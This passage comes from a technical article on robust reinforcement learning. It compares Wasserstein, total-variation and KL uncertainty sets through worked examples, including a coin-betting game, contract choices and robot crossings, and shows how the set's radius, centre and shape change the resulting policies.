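The radius at which the action changes can be larger than the radius at which the bet's worst-case payoff reaches zero, because one model need not be worst for both the bet and the future. The adversary lowers the payoff of an upward bet from 4 by moving probability from 5 to 4. It lowers the future value by moving probability from 3 to 4 and from 7 to 6, away from the counts that offer the agent good bets. If the agent doesn't bet, the adversary can use its whole budget to lower the future value, but if the agent bets, the adversary uses the budget against the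 bet and the future keeps its nominal value. At a radius of 0.123, the bet's worst-case payoff is zero, but the agent is still slightly better off betting.

Solving the robust Bellman equation with a discount factor of 0.45 gives the exact critical radii. The last column gives the expected profit over 100,000 rounds with fair coins once the agent has also stopped making that row's bet and its mirror image.

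| Count | Nominal chance of winning an upward bet | Critical radius, next payoff only | Critical radius with later rounds | Remaining nominal profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.123 | 0.136 | 25,314 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.451 | 0.472 | 9,934 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.896 | 0.901 | 2,106 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 1.386 | 1.386 | 195 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 1.885 | 1.885 | 0 |

The correction is about 11 per cent for a count of 4 and disappears for a count of 0, because by the time the agent gives up that bet, it has no others left for the adversary to spoil. The discount factor also keeps the correction small, since all later rounds together carry only $0.45/0.55$, or about 0.8, times the weight of the present one.

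Hafsi and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten rounds and no discounting. They used policy gradients, which gradually adjust the probabilities of a randomised policy to raise its robust value. They report the same four policies, and in five training runs at each radius their method agreed completely with the policy from dynamic programming. A simplified version that ignored how policy changes affect values in later rounds chose a different action in more than 60 per cent of cases.

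Without discounting, later rounds carry more weight, and the entry in their table for the upward bet from 3 at a radius of 0.5 is almost a tie. An exact calculation of the recursion puts betting ahead of sitting out by about 0.005 when four rounds remain, but sitting out is still better when fewer remain. Their solver approximates each worst-case value by searching over a grid, which can only understate it. This may explain why the reported policy sits out throughout. The gap is too small to matter for profits, but it shows that later rounds can raise a critical radius above the radius being tested.

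### The value slides and the action jumps

The robust value of the game changes gradually as the ball grows. Neufeld and Sester prove a bound on how far it can fall. Let $V^{\text{true}}$ be the best value attainable under the true model and $V$ the robust value. If the true model lies in the ball, then

$$0\le V^{\text{true}}(x)-V(x)\le 2L_r\,\rho\,(1+\gamma)\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\sum_{j=0}^{i}L_P^{\,j}.$$

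Here $L_r$ is the fastest rate at which the reward changes with the state, action and next state. $L_P$ measures how strongly the true next-state distribution depends on the state and action, and the bound requires $\gamma L_P<1$. The right-hand side is proportional to $\rho$, so the gap shrinks to zero as the radius does.

In the coin game, the next throw doesn't depend on the state or the action, so $L_P=0$. One extra head can turn a loss of 1 into a win of 1, so $L_r=2$. The bound is then about $10.5\rho$. The agent can always secure 0 by sitting out, and no policy can earn more than $1/0.55\approx 1.82$, so the gap can't exceed 1.82. The bound is therefore uninformative for any radius above about 0.17, which includes all three radii in the experiment. It does show that a small error in the radius causes only a small error in the value.

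A small change in the radius can change the action even when it barely changes the robust value. Suppose one designer chooses a radius of 0.47 and another chooses 0.48. They compute nearly the same robust values, but the first agent bets from states 3 and 7 and the second does not. If the coins are fair, the first agent earns about \$25,300 in 100,000 rounds and the second about \$9,900. Increasing the radius from 0.48 to 0.90, however, does not change any bets.

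When researchers report that their results are not sensitive to the radius, it matters whether they checked values or actions, and whether they tried radii on both sides of the one at which the action changes. Neufeld and Sester call the choice of radius extremely important, and their policies support this claim. Choosing the radius from data is a separate problem.

### How fast does a robust value fall?

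A formula that Neufeld and Sester use in their algorithm shows the shape of the curve. For a fixed function $f$ of the next count, such as the reward plus a given estimate of later value,

$$\min_{W_1(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_{\lambda\ge 0}\Big\{\mathbb E_{X\sim\hat p}\big[\min_y\big(f(y)+\lambda\,|X-y|\big)\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

One can read $\lambda$ as a penalty on the adversary for each unit of probability it moves by one place. This penalty replaces the budget, and at the right $\lambda$ the adversary uses exactly as much transport as the budget would have allowed. For any fixed $\lambda$, the expression in braces is a straight line in the radius $\rho$ with slope $-\lambda$. The robust value at each radius is the highest of these lines, so it is convex in $\rho$. It falls fastest at small radii and then more and more slowly as the radius grows.

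For the upward bet from 3, again counting only the next payoff, the slope is $-2$ while the adversary takes probability from 4. At a radius of 0.205, no probability is left at 4, so the adversary must take it from 5, two places away, and the slope becomes $-1$. After 0.697, it must take probability from 6, and the slope is $-\tfrac23$. At 2.07, the bet is certain to lose and the curve is flat.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (Hou, Pang and colleagues, 2020) uses the Lagrange multiplier on the radius constraint for a sensitivity analysis. The paper works with costs rather than rewards, so the worst-case value rises with the radius, at the rate $\gamma\lambda^*$ in one step of the Bellman equation, where $\lambda^*$ is the optimal multiplier. When $\lambda^*$ reaches zero, the ball already contains the worst possible distribution, and enlarging it has no effect.

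The robust value is convex in the radius for TV and KL as well as $W_1$. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be worst-case distributions at radii $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$. For all three distances, an equal mixture of $p_1$ and $p_2$ is at most $(\rho_1+\rho_2)/2$ from the nominal distribution, so the adversary can choose it at that radius. The mixture gives the average of the two robust values, so the robust value at the midpoint radius is at most that average. The same argument works for any other weights. It covers a single step with later values held fixed.

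### Why a larger radius can undo a switch

The robust action is the one with the higher curve, and two convex curves can have almost any relation to each other, including never crossing. Hafsi and colleagues give an example with a bandit, a decision problem in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several actions, called arms, each with its own reward distribution. If rewards can be any real number, an arm with nominal mean $\mu$ has a worst-case mean of exactly $\mu-\rho$ over a $W_1$ ball of radius $\rho$. If every arm has the same radius, all the robust values fall by the same amount, so the ranking never changes and there is no critical radius. The agent switches only if the designer gives the nominally better arm a radius that is larger by more than the difference in nominal means.

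Curves can also cross twice. Suppose that a delivery firm has to choose between two contracts for a single job. Contract A pays 20 if the job succeeds and 5 if it fails, and nominally it succeeds with probability 0.2. Contract B pays 8 on success and nothing on failure, and nominally it succeeds with probability 0.95. Their nominal values are

$$0.2\times 20+0.8\times 5=8\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.95\times 8=7.6.$$

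Suppose each contract's success probability can fall by up to $\rho$. This uncertainty set is a TV ball of radius $\rho$, and also a $W_1$ ball of the same radius if success and failure are one unit apart. Contract A loses 15 per unit of probability moved, so its robust value is $8-15\rho$ until $\rho=0.2$. At that radius its success probability reaches zero, and the contract still pays 5. Contract B loses only 8 per unit, but its value keeps falling beyond $\rho=0.2$.

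| Radius | Robust value of A | Robust value of B | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.00 | 7.60 | A |
| 0.05 | 7.25 | 7.20 | A |
| 0.10 | 6.50 | 6.80 | B |
| 0.20 | 5.00 | 6.00 | B |
| 0.30 | 5.00 | 5.20 | B |
| 0.40 | 5.00 | 4.40 | A |

The firm switches from A to B at a radius of about 0.057 and back to A at 0.325. Between those radii, it gives up 0.4 of nominal value for protection. Beyond 0.325, it makes the same choice as a firm that trusts the nominal model, even though its uncertainty set is much more pessimistic. Small errors in the probabilities lower A's value more because its bonus is large, while large errors lower B's value more because it has no guaranteed payment. KL balls give the same pattern, with switches at radii of about 0.005 and 0.49.

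A single decision cannot switch back in this way if the safe action is worth the same under every model. Enlarging a ball never removes a model from it, so the robust value of the risky action can only fall or stay level. Once that value is below the safe action's constant value, it stays below. The coin game works this way when only the next payoff counts, because sitting out always pays 0. Many practical decisions have no action with a constant value. If the firm tested only radii of 0.05 and 0.40, it would choose contract A both times and might wrongly conclude that the radius made no difference.

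## How do the centre and the shape of the set decide which way the policy errs?

In the coin game, the agent with a radius of 1 earns very little even when the true coins are in its uncertainty set. A smaller radius would help, but the designer can also move the centre or replace the ball with a short list of models. These choices affect whether the policy tends to refuse good bets or accept bad ones.

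### Two coins instead of a ball

Sester and Decker compare lists with balls in the same game, now with a discount factor of 0.95. In one comparison, the designer suspects that the ten coins are either fair or land heads with probability 0.6, so the set is a list of two models, Bin(10, 0.5) and Bin(10, 0.6). In the other, the suspected probability of heads for the biased coins is 0.3, so the list contains Bin(10, 0.5) and Bin(10, 0.3). For each list, they also take the smallest $W_1$ ball around the fair-coin model that contains the biased one. The ball's radius is 1 for the 0.6 coins and 2 for the 0.3 coins.

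Solving the robust Bellman equation gives these policies:

| Uncertainty set | Bets up from | Sits out at | Bets down from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only (nominal) | 0 to 4 | 5 | 6 to 10 |
| List: 0.5 and 0.6 | 0 to 4 | 5 and 6 | 7 to 10 |
| List: 0.5 and 0.3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 0 and 1 | 2 to 8 | 9 and 10 |
| Ball of radius 2 | never | always | never |

With the first list, the agent gives up only the downward bet from 6, which wins 62 per cent of the time with fair coins but 37 per cent with the 0.6 coins. It keeps the downward bet from 7, which wins 62 per cent of the time even with the 0.6 coins. With the second list, the agent keeps every downward bet but gives up the upward bets from 3 and 4, which become losing bets with the 0.3 coins.

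Sester and Decker then calculate the expected reward per throw, in dollars, for a range of true coins. Bold marks the best policy in each row.

| True probability of heads | Nominal | List 0.5, 0.6 | List 0.5, 0.3 | Ball, radius 1 | Ball, radius 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.3108 | −0.3110 | −0.2438 | −0.0774 | **0.0000** |
| 0.2 | −0.1851 | −0.1905 | 0.0499 | **0.1510** | 0.0000 |
| 0.3 | −0.0098 | −0.0431 | **0.2100** | 0.1117 | 0.0000 |
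| 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.1567 | **0.2473** | 0.0442 | 0.0000 |
| 0.5 | **0.3541** | 0.3036 | 0.2267 | 0.0211 | 0.0000 |
| 0.6 | 0.2311 | **0.2979** | 0.1189 | 0.0442 | 0.0000 |
| 0.7 | −0.0098 | **0.1301** | −0.0519 | 0.1117 | 0.0000 |
| 0.8 | −0.1851 | −0.1028 | −0.1913 | **0.1510** | 0.0000 |
| 0.9 | −0.3108 | −0.2997 | −0.3110 | −0.0774 | **0.0000** |

If the coins are fair, protecting against the 0.6 coins reduces the nominal reward by 14 per cent with the list and by 94 per cent with the ball. If the coins do land heads with probability 0.6, the list raises the reward from 0.231 without protection to 0.298, while the ball lowers it to 0.044, even though that bias determined the ball's radius.

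The order changes when the true coins are far from anything on the lists. At 0.2 and 0.8, the policy for the radius-1 ball is the best of the five, and at 0.1 and 0.9, only the policy that never bets avoids a loss. The coins at 0.2 and 0.8 lie well outside the ball, but its agent bets only on extreme counts, and those bets remain good under a strong bias in either direction. Sester and Decker conclude that neither kind of set is uniformly better, and their table supports that conclusion. The nominal policy is the best of the five only when the coins are fair.

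### What else the ball contains

The designer wanted protection against coins biased towards heads. A ball around the fair coins extends equally far in every direction, so at a radius of 1 it contains both the 0.4 coins and the 0.6 coins. The agent therefore gives up upward bets that a bias towards heads would only improve.

The non-binomial distributions in the ball do most of the damage. If the adversary had to choose a binomial distribution, it could spoil the upward bet from 4 only by lowering the probability of heads to about 0.452, which is a distance of 0.48 from the fair coins. Without that restriction it needs a distance of only 0.123. The gap is large for every upward bet:

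| Count | Probability of heads at which the bet breaks even | Distance of those coins from fair ones | Distance an unrestricted adversary needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.452 | 0.48 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.355 | 1.45 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.259 | 2.41 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 3.38 | 1.386 |
| 0 | 0.067 | 4.33 | 1.885 |

These distances count only the next payoff. They also show that the effect of a given radius depends on the set. A radius of 1 is enough to spoil three of the upward bets if the adversary is unrestricted, but only one if it has to use binomial coins.

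We can separate the two effects by adding an intermediate set that contains only the coins from 0.4 to 0.6. An agent with this set sits out at 4, 5 and 6 and bets everywhere else.

| Uncertainty set | Reward with fair coins | Reward with 0.6 coins |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins only | 0.354 | 0.231 |
| Fair coins and 0.6 coins | 0.304 | 0.298 |
| All coins from 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.253 | 0.223 |
| Ball of radius 1 | 0.021 | 0.044 |

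With fair coins, adding the tails-biased coins to the uncertainty set lowers the reward by about 0.05 per throw, and adding the non-binomial distributions lowers it by another 0.23. Making the set symmetric is enough by itself to cancel the benefit of protection. With the 0.6 coins, the agent avoids a bad bet from 6 but also refuses a good one from 4, and it ends slightly behind the nominal policy.

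The share of the loss due to the mirror-image coins depends on the radius. For the comparison with the 0.3 coins, the intermediate set runs from 0.3 to 0.7. The reward with fair coins falls from 0.227 for the list to 0.099 for the intermediate set and zero for the ball. Here the mirror-image coins account for more than half of the loss, because coins as biased as 0.7 spoil the downward bets from 6 and 7.

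Adding a non-binomial distribution to the list is not always harmful. Suppose that before each throw someone secretly picks the fair coins or the 0.6 coins with equal probability. The number of heads then has a non-binomial distribution, but adding this mixture to the list changes nothing. A downward bet from 6 wins with probability 0.623 under the fair coins and 0.367 under the 0.6 coins, so under the mixture it wins with the average probability, 0.495. An average is never lower than the smaller of the two numbers, so the adversary has no reason to choose the mixture.

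As in the safe-or-risky decision, adding any mixture of the listed models to the list leaves the robust policy unchanged. The set of all such mixtures is the convex hull of the list. A list of two models therefore protects against infinitely many distributions, and the gaps between its models do not explain why it is less cautious than a ball.

The ball is more cautious because it includes distributions outside the hull. From a count of 2, an upward bet wins with probability 0.945 under the fair coins and 0.988 under the 0.6 coins, so it wins with probability at least 0.945 under every mixture. In the ball of radius 1, the adversary can push that probability below one half. Whether this protection is worth having depends on whether the extra distributions could occur. If the only doubt concerns the bias of ten independent coins, they are impossible. If the coins might influence one another,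 or someone might misreport the counts, some of them are possible and the short list leaves them out.

### Moving the centre

The designer can keep a ball as the uncertainty set and still make the policy much less cautious by moving the ball's centre. The fair coins and the 0.6 coins are 1 apart in $W_1$ distance. A ball centred on one needs a radius of 1 to contain the other, but a ball centred on Bin(10, 0.55) contains both with a radius of 0.5. No smaller radius works, because the distances from any centre to the two models must add up to at least 1.

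The critical radii must be recalculated for the new centre. From a count of 3, the next count is higher with probability 0.898 under Bin(10, 0.55), so the adversary must move 0.398 of probability to make the bet break even. It moves 0.160 from 4, 0.234 from 5 and 0.004 from 6, over distances of 1, 2 and 3. Multiplying each amount by its distance and adding the results gives a critical radius of about 0.64, which is larger than the set's radius, so the agent still bets. The critical radius for a downward bet from 8 is 0.63. It is only 0.24 for the upward bet from 4 and 0.23 for the downward bet from 7, so the agent gives up both. It therefore bets up from 0 to 3, sits out from 4 to 7, and bets down from 8 to 10. Later rounds do not change any of these choices, even with a discount factor of 0.95.

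The next table compares this policy with two of the earlier ones.

| True probability of heads | List 0.5, 0.6 | Radius 1 around 0.5 | Radius 0.5 around 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.043 | 0.112 | 0.088 |
| 0.4 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.186 |
| 0.5 | 0.304 | 0.021 | 0.176 |
| 0.6 | 0.298 | 0.044 | 0.173 |
| 0.7 | 0.130 | 0.112 | 0.177 |
| 0.8 | −0.103 | 0.151 | 0.044 |

With fair coins, the recentred ball earns about eight times as much as the original one, although both contain the two models the designer had in mind. It still earns much less than the list at 0.5 and 0.6, since its adversary can choose non-binomial distributions. But at 0.4 and 0.7, which the designer did not foresee, it earns more than either of the other sets, partly because its policy refuses some bets near the middle that a bias in one direction or the other would spoil.

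The larger ball is still better at 0.3 and 0.8. Recentring halves the radius by removing protection against models that the designer considers unlikely, including the 0.4 coins. A designer with equal reason to fear a bias in either direction cannot reduce the radius this way, because any $W_1$ ball that contains both the 0.4 coins and the 0.6 coins has a radius of at least 1, wherever its centre is.

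Moving the centre also changes the nominal model, and so changes what counts as conservative. Under Bin(10, 0.55), a downward bet from 6 wins slightly less than half the time, so the agent refuses it even at a radius of zero. If 0.55 is the designer's best guess, refusing the bet isn't conservative. But if the designer thinks the coins are probably fair and moved the centre only to get a smaller ball, the agent is giving up a bet that the designer's best guess favours.

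### A centre on the favourable side

An error in the centre can also make the agent take too much risk. Suppose the coins land heads with probability 0.6 but the designer has estimated 0.45. At a count of 6, the agent is offered a downward bet. Under the estimated model, the bet has a 74 per cent chance of winning, but the true chance is 37 per cent and the expected loss is 0.27.

The designer adds a $W_1$ ball of radius 0.2 because estimates can be wrong. The adversary moves 0.2 of probability from 5 to 6, which lowers the chance of winning to 54 per cent. The bet still looks profitable in the worst case, so the robust agent takes it. With the same radius around the fair coins, the worst-case chance would be 42 per cent and the agent would refuse. An error of 0.05 in the centre's probability of heads roughly doubles the distance to the threshold, from 0.12 to 0.24.

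The positive worst-case payoff is falsely reassuring here because it is a lower bound only for models in the ball, and the true model lies outside the ball, 1.5 from its centre. A radius of 1.5 would include the true model, but the agent would then bet only from 0, 9 and 10, earning about 0.04 per throw with the true coins. A large radius can compensate for a bad centre, but the agent gives up many good bets along with the bad one.

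Even a careful designer can get a favourable centre from data collected under easy conditions, such as the mild winters in which the delivery robots made their crossings, or from choosing the option that looks best. Suppose ten risky actions each succeed with probability 0.54, just below the 0.55 at which the safe payment of 0.10 is equally good. If the designer tries each action 100 times, there is about a three-in-four chance that at least one will succeed 60 or more times. If the designer then builds a ball around the highest estimate, the critical radius is at least 0.05 in TV distance, even though the safe action is better.

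*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on data-driven decisions, allows any predictive model to supply the centre, including a generative one. It calibrates the radius separately, as a statistical quantity. This separation is useful because scatter and bias in the estimates have different remedies. A larger radius is a reasonable response when estimates scatter widely around the truth, but when they are consistently too favourable, correcting the centre sacrifices much less nominal return than enlarging the ball until it reaches the truth.

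### What a finite list leaves out

A list lets the designer state exactly which models count as plausible, but its main weakness is that the designer may leave out the one that matters. A list containing only the fair coin and the 0.6 coin gives the agent no protection against a bias towards tails. When the probability of heads is 0.4, the robust policy earns 0.157 and the nominal policy earns 0.231. The difference comes entirely from the downward bet from 6, which wins 83 per cent of the time at that probability but which the robust policy gives up to guard against a bias towards heads. When the probability is 0.3, both policies lose money and the robust one loses more. The robust policy is therefore too cautious about the downward bet from 6, even though it is too bold about other bets.

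Adding more coins between those on the list does not help. The chance of winning an upward bet rises steadily with the probability of heads, and the chance of winning a downward bet falls, so a coin between 0.5 and 0.6 is never the worst one for the next payoff. Sester and Decker trained agents on lists of 2, 5 and 11 evenly spaced coins in this range. After a million updates, the learned policies agreed with the exact ones at every count in all 30 runs. But when the method estimated the models from samples, average training time rose from 0.27 seconds with two coins to 1.33 seconds with eleven, because the method samples every coin on the list at each update.

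In other problems, intermediate models can matter because a reward may be lowest at a moderate value of the unknown parameter. Sester and Decker prove that a fine enough grid of parameters approximates the robust values of the whole range. They prove a similar result for $W_1$ balls, but the lists required are enormous. If every probability has to be a multiple of 0.05, there are about 30 million distributions over the eleven possible counts, including those outside the ball. A short list and a ball therefore represent different assumptions about what might be true, even though a long enough list can approximate a ball.

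The models on a list also have to imply different decisions. Steimle, Ahluwalia and colleagues, in *Decomposition Methods for Solving Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Models*, study lists in which each entry is a complete model that holds for the whole process. They mainly maximise a weighted average of a policy's returns across the models, though they also consider the worst case. In their machine-maintenance test problems, planning with several models tended to help more when the models' parameters varied more. When the models were similar, a single model with average parameters could be nearly as good. Under the maximin rule, as shown earlier, departing from the nominal policy improves the guarantee only if some model reverses the ranking.

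In finance, an uncertainty set is often built from a list of scenarios, and the designer can let their probabilities vary without adding new ones. *Comparing Mixture, Box, and Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) contrasts two such sets, mixture and box, with a Wasserstein ball for managing assets against future liabilities. The mixture and box sets use only the scenarios in the data, whereas the ball includes every distribution close enough to the observed one, even if it uses other scenarios. The mixture and box sets can therefore make a recorded crash more likely, but they can't include a crash deeper than any on record.

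An experiment by Sester and Decker with seven large American stocks shows that a list does not guarantee a bold policy either. Each day the agent could buy a stock, sell it short or hold no position. It earned 1 for predicting the direction of the next return and lost 1 for getting it wrong, with a small charge for changing position. For each stock, the list contained four models, one each estimated from the 250 days with the strongest rise, the 250 with the strongest fall, the 250 with the most frequent reversals, and the whole training period up to 2021.

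| Average reward per day | January 2022 to February 2023 | February 2023 to January 2024 | January 2024 to November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust policy for the list | −0.0048 | −0.0035 | −0.0024 |
| Policy for the model from all training data | −0.0346 | 0.0566 | 0.0687 |
| Buying and holding | −0.0304 | 0.0878 | 0.1009 |

The robust policy avoided most of the loss in the falling market of the first period and missed nearly all the gains in the two rising ones. This is to be expected, because the list combines a model fitted to a strong rise, which tends to make selling short look bad, with one fitted to a strong fall, which tends to make buying look bad. Holding no position would have earned a reward of zero, slightly more than the robust policy earned in any of the three periods. The rewards are based on correct predictions of direction rather than money, so they do not show what an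 investor would have earned.

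## How do Wasserstein, total variation and KL sets differ in the adversaries they admit?

Every ball in the coin game used the Wasserstein distance, but many papers use other measures. The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) calls KL the most prevalent divergence in robust MDPs and traces its use to the 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui. The choice matters because TV limits how much probability the adversary moves, KL limits the factors by which it changes the probabilities, and $W_1$ limits the amount moved multiplied by the distance it is moved.

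### One crossing, four adversaries

Suppose the delivery robot's icy crossing can end in four places along a line. The robot can reach home (worth 50), be scratched one unit from home (worth 30), be wrecked five units from home (worth 0), or end up in the river ten units from home (worth −20, because recovering it costs money). The nominal model gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 and 0, and no robot has ever been recorded in the river.

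The next table shows the adversarial distribution for a radius of 0.1 under each measure. It includes the chi-square divergence, a relative of KL.

| Set | Home | Scratched | Wrecked | River | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0 | 47.4 |
| TV | 0.800 | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.100 | 40.4 |
| KL | 0.769 | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0 | 42.5 |
| Chi-square | 0.815 | 0.131 | 0.055 | 0 | 44.7 |
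| $W_1$ | 0.800 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0 | 45.4 |

If the detour has a guaranteed value of 44, the robot takes it under TV and KL but crosses under chi-square and $W_1$, even though the nominal model, the values and the radius are the same.

*Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* (Huang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) lists an exact formula for each of these worst-case values. The formulas are called duals because they replace a search over distributions with a search over a single number. In each formula, $f(y)$ is the value of outcome $y$, and $X$ is an outcome drawn from the nominal distribution $\hat p$.

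**Total variation.** The formula is

$$\min_{\mathrm{TV}(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_{\tau}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\min(f(X),\tau)\big]-\rho\,\big(\tau-\min_y f(y)\big)\Big\}.$$

The formula caps every outcome's value at $\tau$, takes the nominal average, and subtracts $\rho$ times the gap between the cap and the worst state's value. The adversary moves a total probability of $\rho$ to the worst state, taking it from the best outcomes first. The optimal $\tau$ is the value of the outcome at which it stops. In the crossing example, it takes 0.1 from home, so the cap is 50 and the loss is $0.1\times 70=7$. Because the last term is a minimum over all states, including those the nominal model never reaches, the adversary can put this probability on the river.

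A contamination set is similar to a TV set in that the adversary moves a share $\delta$ of the probability to the worst outcome, but it takes that share from every outcome in proportion to its probability instead of from the best outcomes first. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal, 2025) gives the worst-case value as $(1-\delta)\,\mathbb E[f(X)]+\delta\min_y f(y)$. For the crossing, this is 40.7, slightly better than under TV.

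**KL divergence.** Here the formula is

$$\min_{\mathrm{KL}(p\|\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_{\eta\ge 0}\Big\{-\eta\ln\mathbb E\big[e^{-f(X)/\eta}\big]-\eta\rho\Big\},$$

and, for $\eta>0$, the adversarial distribution is

$$p(y)=\frac{\hat p(y)\,e^{-f(y)/\eta}}{\mathbb E\big[e^{-f(X)/\eta}\big]}.$$

The adversary reweights the existing outcomes, and an outcome's weight grows exponentially as its value falls. The probabilities hardly change when the temperature $\eta$ is high and concentrate on the worst of these outcomes when it is low. In the crossing, the best $\eta$ is about 29, so each 10 points of lost value multiply an outcome's weight by about 1.4. Home keeps 85 per cent of its probability, while the probability of a wreck becomes almost five times as large. The river's probability stays at zero because the formula can only multiply existing probabilities.

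*Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs* (Wang, Gadot and colleagues, 2023) writes the same weights as $e^{-(f(y)-\omega)/\kappa}$. These weights shift probability from outcomes worth more than the threshold $\omega$ to outcomes worth less. The paper proves that $\omega$ lies between the worst-case average and the nominal average. In the crossing, $\omega$ is 45.4. To train a policy, the algorithm uses a simulator of the nominal model to draw several possible next states at each step, then picks one at random, favouring those with low values. An ordinary learning method can then train on the chosen states as if they came from the real system.

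The KL adversary ignores where an outcome lies. *Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) notes that worst-case averages over KL and other divergence sets are "law invariant", meaning they depend only on how probable each value is. Two routes with the same probabilities of the same values therefore have the same robust value, even if one passes much closer to danger.

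**Chi-square divergence.** This measure is the nominal average of $(p/\hat p-1)^2$, and its formula is

$$\min_{\chi^2(p\|\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_\tau\Big\{\tau-\sqrt{(1+\rho)\,\mathbb E\big[(\tau-f(X))_+^2\big]}\Big\},$$

where the plus sign means that negative values count as zero. This adversary also reweights existing outcomes only, but its weights rise in a straight line as the value falls. It multiplies the probability of a wreck by 2.7.

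**Wasserstein distance.** For a general ground distance $d$, the formula from the coin game becomes

$$\min_{W_1(p,\hat p)\le\rho}\mathbb E_p[f]=\max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\mathbb E\big[\min_y\big(f(y)+\lambda\,d(X,y)\big)\big]-\lambda\rho\Big\}.$$

For each nominal outcome, the adversary looks for a state bad enough to justify moving probability there, given a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of distance. It therefore prefers the move with the largest loss per unit of distance. That loss is 20 for moving probability from home to scratched, 10 for wrecked and 7 for the river, so the adversary uses its whole budget to move probability to scratched. Like the TV adversary, it could move probability to the river, but the river is too far away for that to be the best use of the budget.

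### The same bets measured three ways

In the coin game, an upward bet breaks even when its chance of winning falls to one half. If $a$ is the nominal chance of winning and only the next payoff counts, the TV adversary has to move $a-\tfrac12$. The cheapest way for the KL adversary to get there is to scale all winning counts by one factor and all losing counts by another, which costs

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{a}+\tfrac12\ln\frac{1/2}{1-a}=-\tfrac12\ln\big(4a(1-a)\big).$$

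The table sets these critical radii beside the $W_1$ values worked out earlier.

| Count | Nominal chance of winning | TV | KL | $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.623 | 0.123 | 0.031 | 0.123 |
| 3 | 0.828 | 0.328 | 0.282 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.945 | 0.445 | 0.788 | 0.896 |
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.489 | 1.579 | 1.386 |
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.499 | 2.773 | 1.885 |

At a radius of 0.5, the TV agent stops betting, while the KL and $W_1$ agents still bet up from 0, 1 and 2. At a radius of 2, the $W_1$ agent has also stopped, but the KL agent still bets that ten tosses will include a head.

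The TV radii cluster near one half, because moving half of the probability is enough to spoil any bet. Increasing the radius from 0.44 to 0.50 removes the last three upward bets. The KL radii keep growing as a loss becomes rarer. When the count drops from 1 to 0, the chance of losing falls from 11 in 1,024 to 1 in 1,024, which raises the TV radius by only 0.01 but the KL radius by 1.19. The critical radii for chi-square grow even faster, from 0.064 for a count of 4 to 255 for a count of 0.

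However, all of these measures rank the upward bets in the same order. Any pattern of bets that one kind of ball produces in this game, another can produce at a suitable radius, though this isn't true of every set of decisions.

### When the measures disagree about which risk to refuse

Suppose a robot has two optional jobs. The nominal model gives a bridge crossing a success rate of 0.99, and the crossing is worth attempting as long as the rate is above 0.90. A tight doorway has a nominal success rate of 0.60 and is worth attempting above 0.50. The critical radii are:

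| Job | Fall in success rate to break even | TV | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.99 to 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.144 |
| Doorway | 0.60 to 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.020 |

With a TV radius of 0.095, the robot refuses the bridge and attempts the doorway, whereas with a KL radius of 0.05 it attempts the bridge and refuses the doorway. As the radius grows, the robot refuses the bridge first under TV and the doorway first under KL, so adjusting the radius can't make the order the same.

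The KL order makes more sense if the designer's uncertainty comes from limited data. After 100 trials, the standard error of a success rate is about 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.05 at 0.60, so a fall to 0.90 on the bridge would be nine standard errors, whereas a fall to 0.50 at the doorway would be two. The TV order makes more sense if the designer fears that something outside the model will cause a fixed share of attempts to fail, whichever job the robot is doing.

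With $W_1$, the order depends on how far each failure state is from success, because moving a given probability ten units uses ten times as much of the radius as moving it one unit. If failing on the bridge takes the robot ten units away from success and failing at the doorway takes it one, the critical radii are 0.9 for the bridge and 0.1 for the doorway. If the distances are swapped, the radii are 0.09 and 1.

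These calculations assume that refusing a job has a fixed value. If the cautious action has its own uncertainty ball, TV can fail to encourage caution. For example, an agent can walk beside a cliff or in a lane further back. The edge lane leads to a state worth 10 that is one unit from the drop. The back lane is slower and leads to a state worth 9 that is three units from the drop. The bottom of the cliff is worth −100. Both lanes have balls of the same radius, and the table gives the radius at which the agent moves to the back lane.

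| Measure | No slips in the nominal model | Slip probability of 0.005 in the edge lane |
|---|---|---|
| TV | never | 0.45 |
| KL | never | 0.0014 |
| $W_1$ | 0.014 | 0.006 |

The TV adversary can send the same amount of probability over the cliff from either lane, so walking further back gives no protection. Without slips, the robust values are $10-110\rho$ for the edge lane and $9-109\rho$ for the back lane, so the edge lane stays ahead for every radius below 1. The KL adversary can do nothing without slips, because the nominal model contains no falls to make more likely. If the nominal model includes a small chance of falling from the edge lane and none from the back lane, a tiny KL radius is enough to make the agent step back. Only $W_1$ accounts for the back lane's greater distance from the cliff, so it makes the agent step back even when the nominal model contains no slips.

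Wang and colleagues illustrate their KL method on a similar task, a grid called Cliff Walking. In their nominal model, the agent occasionally slips into a neighbouring cell. The best nominal policy walks along the edge anyway, while the policy learned from the resampled states keeps away from it. Without these slips, all the sampled next states would have been identical and resampling them would have changed nothing.

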